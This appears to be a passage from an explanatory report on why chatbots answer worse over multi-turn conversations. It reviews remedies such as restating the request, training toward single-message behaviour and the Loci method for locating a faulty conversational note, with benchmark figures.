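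Evidence can also change during a conversation, and a test with a fixed collection, like Handa and Azad's, can't measure how a chatbot handles that. Suppose the appliance maker corrects a misprint on its warranty page between the customer's second and third messages. The new search returns the right warranty term, but the chatbot's earlier answer, based on the misprint, is still in the context. Repeating that answer would be consistent but wrong. The chatbot should give the new term and say that it replaces the old one, because the new term alone, though accurate, would leave the customer unable to tell which answer is right.

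The closest evidence is about users who revise what they want over several turns. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) cites Tack and others, who found that models can also do worse in these conversations.

### Starting again with everything restated

Laban and colleagues tested whether repeating the user's information would help, on the code, database, command and mathematics tasks.

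| Average score (out of 100) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in a list, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Spread over turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread over turns, then all restated in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Spread over turns, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A last message that restated everything recovered about half of the loss, while the list in a new conversation recovered more than 90% of it. Both gave the model all the information in one message. The main difference is that the restatement followed an unsuccessful conversation, and with that history GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o 14 points lower. This is stronger evidence that a model's earlier turns do harm than HalluHard's repeated references, because the task is the same each time. The true effect may be larger, since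 the longer conversations gave the models extra chances to answer correctly.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. They didn't test that exact procedure. The list in their experiment came from the original task, whereas a model's own summary could leave out a fact or include one of its wrong assumptions. Users should therefore read the summary before pasting it.

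Handa and Azad tried restating with retrieval. It fully restored scores for the search methods that rephrasing had hurt least, which first pick out names or key terms, but only partly restored scores for the others. Restating changes the search query as well as the prompt, and a long list of remarks is a poor query for a system that searches with the unedited text.

They also tested a method in which the language model plans smaller questions and directs the search itself. Its score fell only about 2 points over a conversation, but this is less impressive because its overall score was the second lowest of any retrieval method. It also used many more tokens.

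### Training against single-turn answers

Models do better when they receive everything at once, so developers can train them to respond in conversations as they would to a single complete message. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) trains a model on conversations and rewards correct answers. It adds a second reward based on how likely the original model would be to give the same reply if it received all the user's information in one message. The training uses only problems on which the original model does better with a single message, so that the model learns from the better behavior.

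*Found in Conversation* (2026) also trains models on their own single-message behavior and teaches them to wait mid-conversation instead of answering too soon. It concludes from tests on five models that training can largely close the gap caused by incomplete requests. The test sets have only about 100 tasks of each kind. One reported recovery is above 100% because Llama 3.2 3B got worse at answering the single-message version after training.

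Neither method gives the model new facts. If the chatbot states the wrong warranty term when it receives the whole question at once, this training would teach it to state the same wrong term at the end of a conversation.

### Finding and repairing the faulty turn

Starting again discards useful information along with the error. In October 2026, Morosini and colleagues proposed a way to find the error instead. Their system, Loci, treats a conversation as a series of notes that the assistant makes about what the user wants. If a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes "before 6 p.m.", every flight it proposes will be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci calculates for each note *i* the probability that it ruled out the right answer:

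$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,\bigl[1 - \tilde{\ell}_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is what the user wants, given all the notes and the rejection. The term ℓ̃<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the note allows *x* and 0 if the note rules *x* out.

Suppose the chatbot is trying to identify the customer's dishwasher, and after a wrong guess three models remain possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The note "bought in 2024" rules out the first two, so its score is 0.9. The note "built-in" rules out only the third, so its score is 0.1. The chatbot should therefore question the date first. Loci deletes a note with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and keeps the rest.

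In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B asked yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. With Loci, it needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges after a first wrong guess, compared with 20.2 when it checked its most recent notes first and 41.8 when it started again. Loci reduced the number of exchanges by 46–79% compared with the best alternative, depending on the subject. It also did better than asking Llama to find its own mistake, perhaps because whatever caused the misunderstanding also affected Llama's diagnosis.

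Restarting the conversation did badly here because the system kept only the fact that its guess was wrong. In Laban and colleagues' version, the facts the user has given carry over to the new conversation. Loci's advantage over restarting was smaller on a set of booking conversations, where asking again took little effort. Loci took 2.6 exchanges there, and restarting took 3.2.

These figures measure how quickly the system recovers, not how often it states something false. Loci also needs a complete list of things the user might want, and assumes the user doesn't change their mind and answers every check correctly. It would be better suited to a chatbot that has to identify a product than to one that explains a policy.

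Of these remedies, only restating has been tested with document retrieval, and none of the experiments uses stored cases. Starting a new conversation removes a wrong answer from the context, but the next search could bring it back if the system stores its answers as cases, as Yin and Leake did, and nobody checks them.
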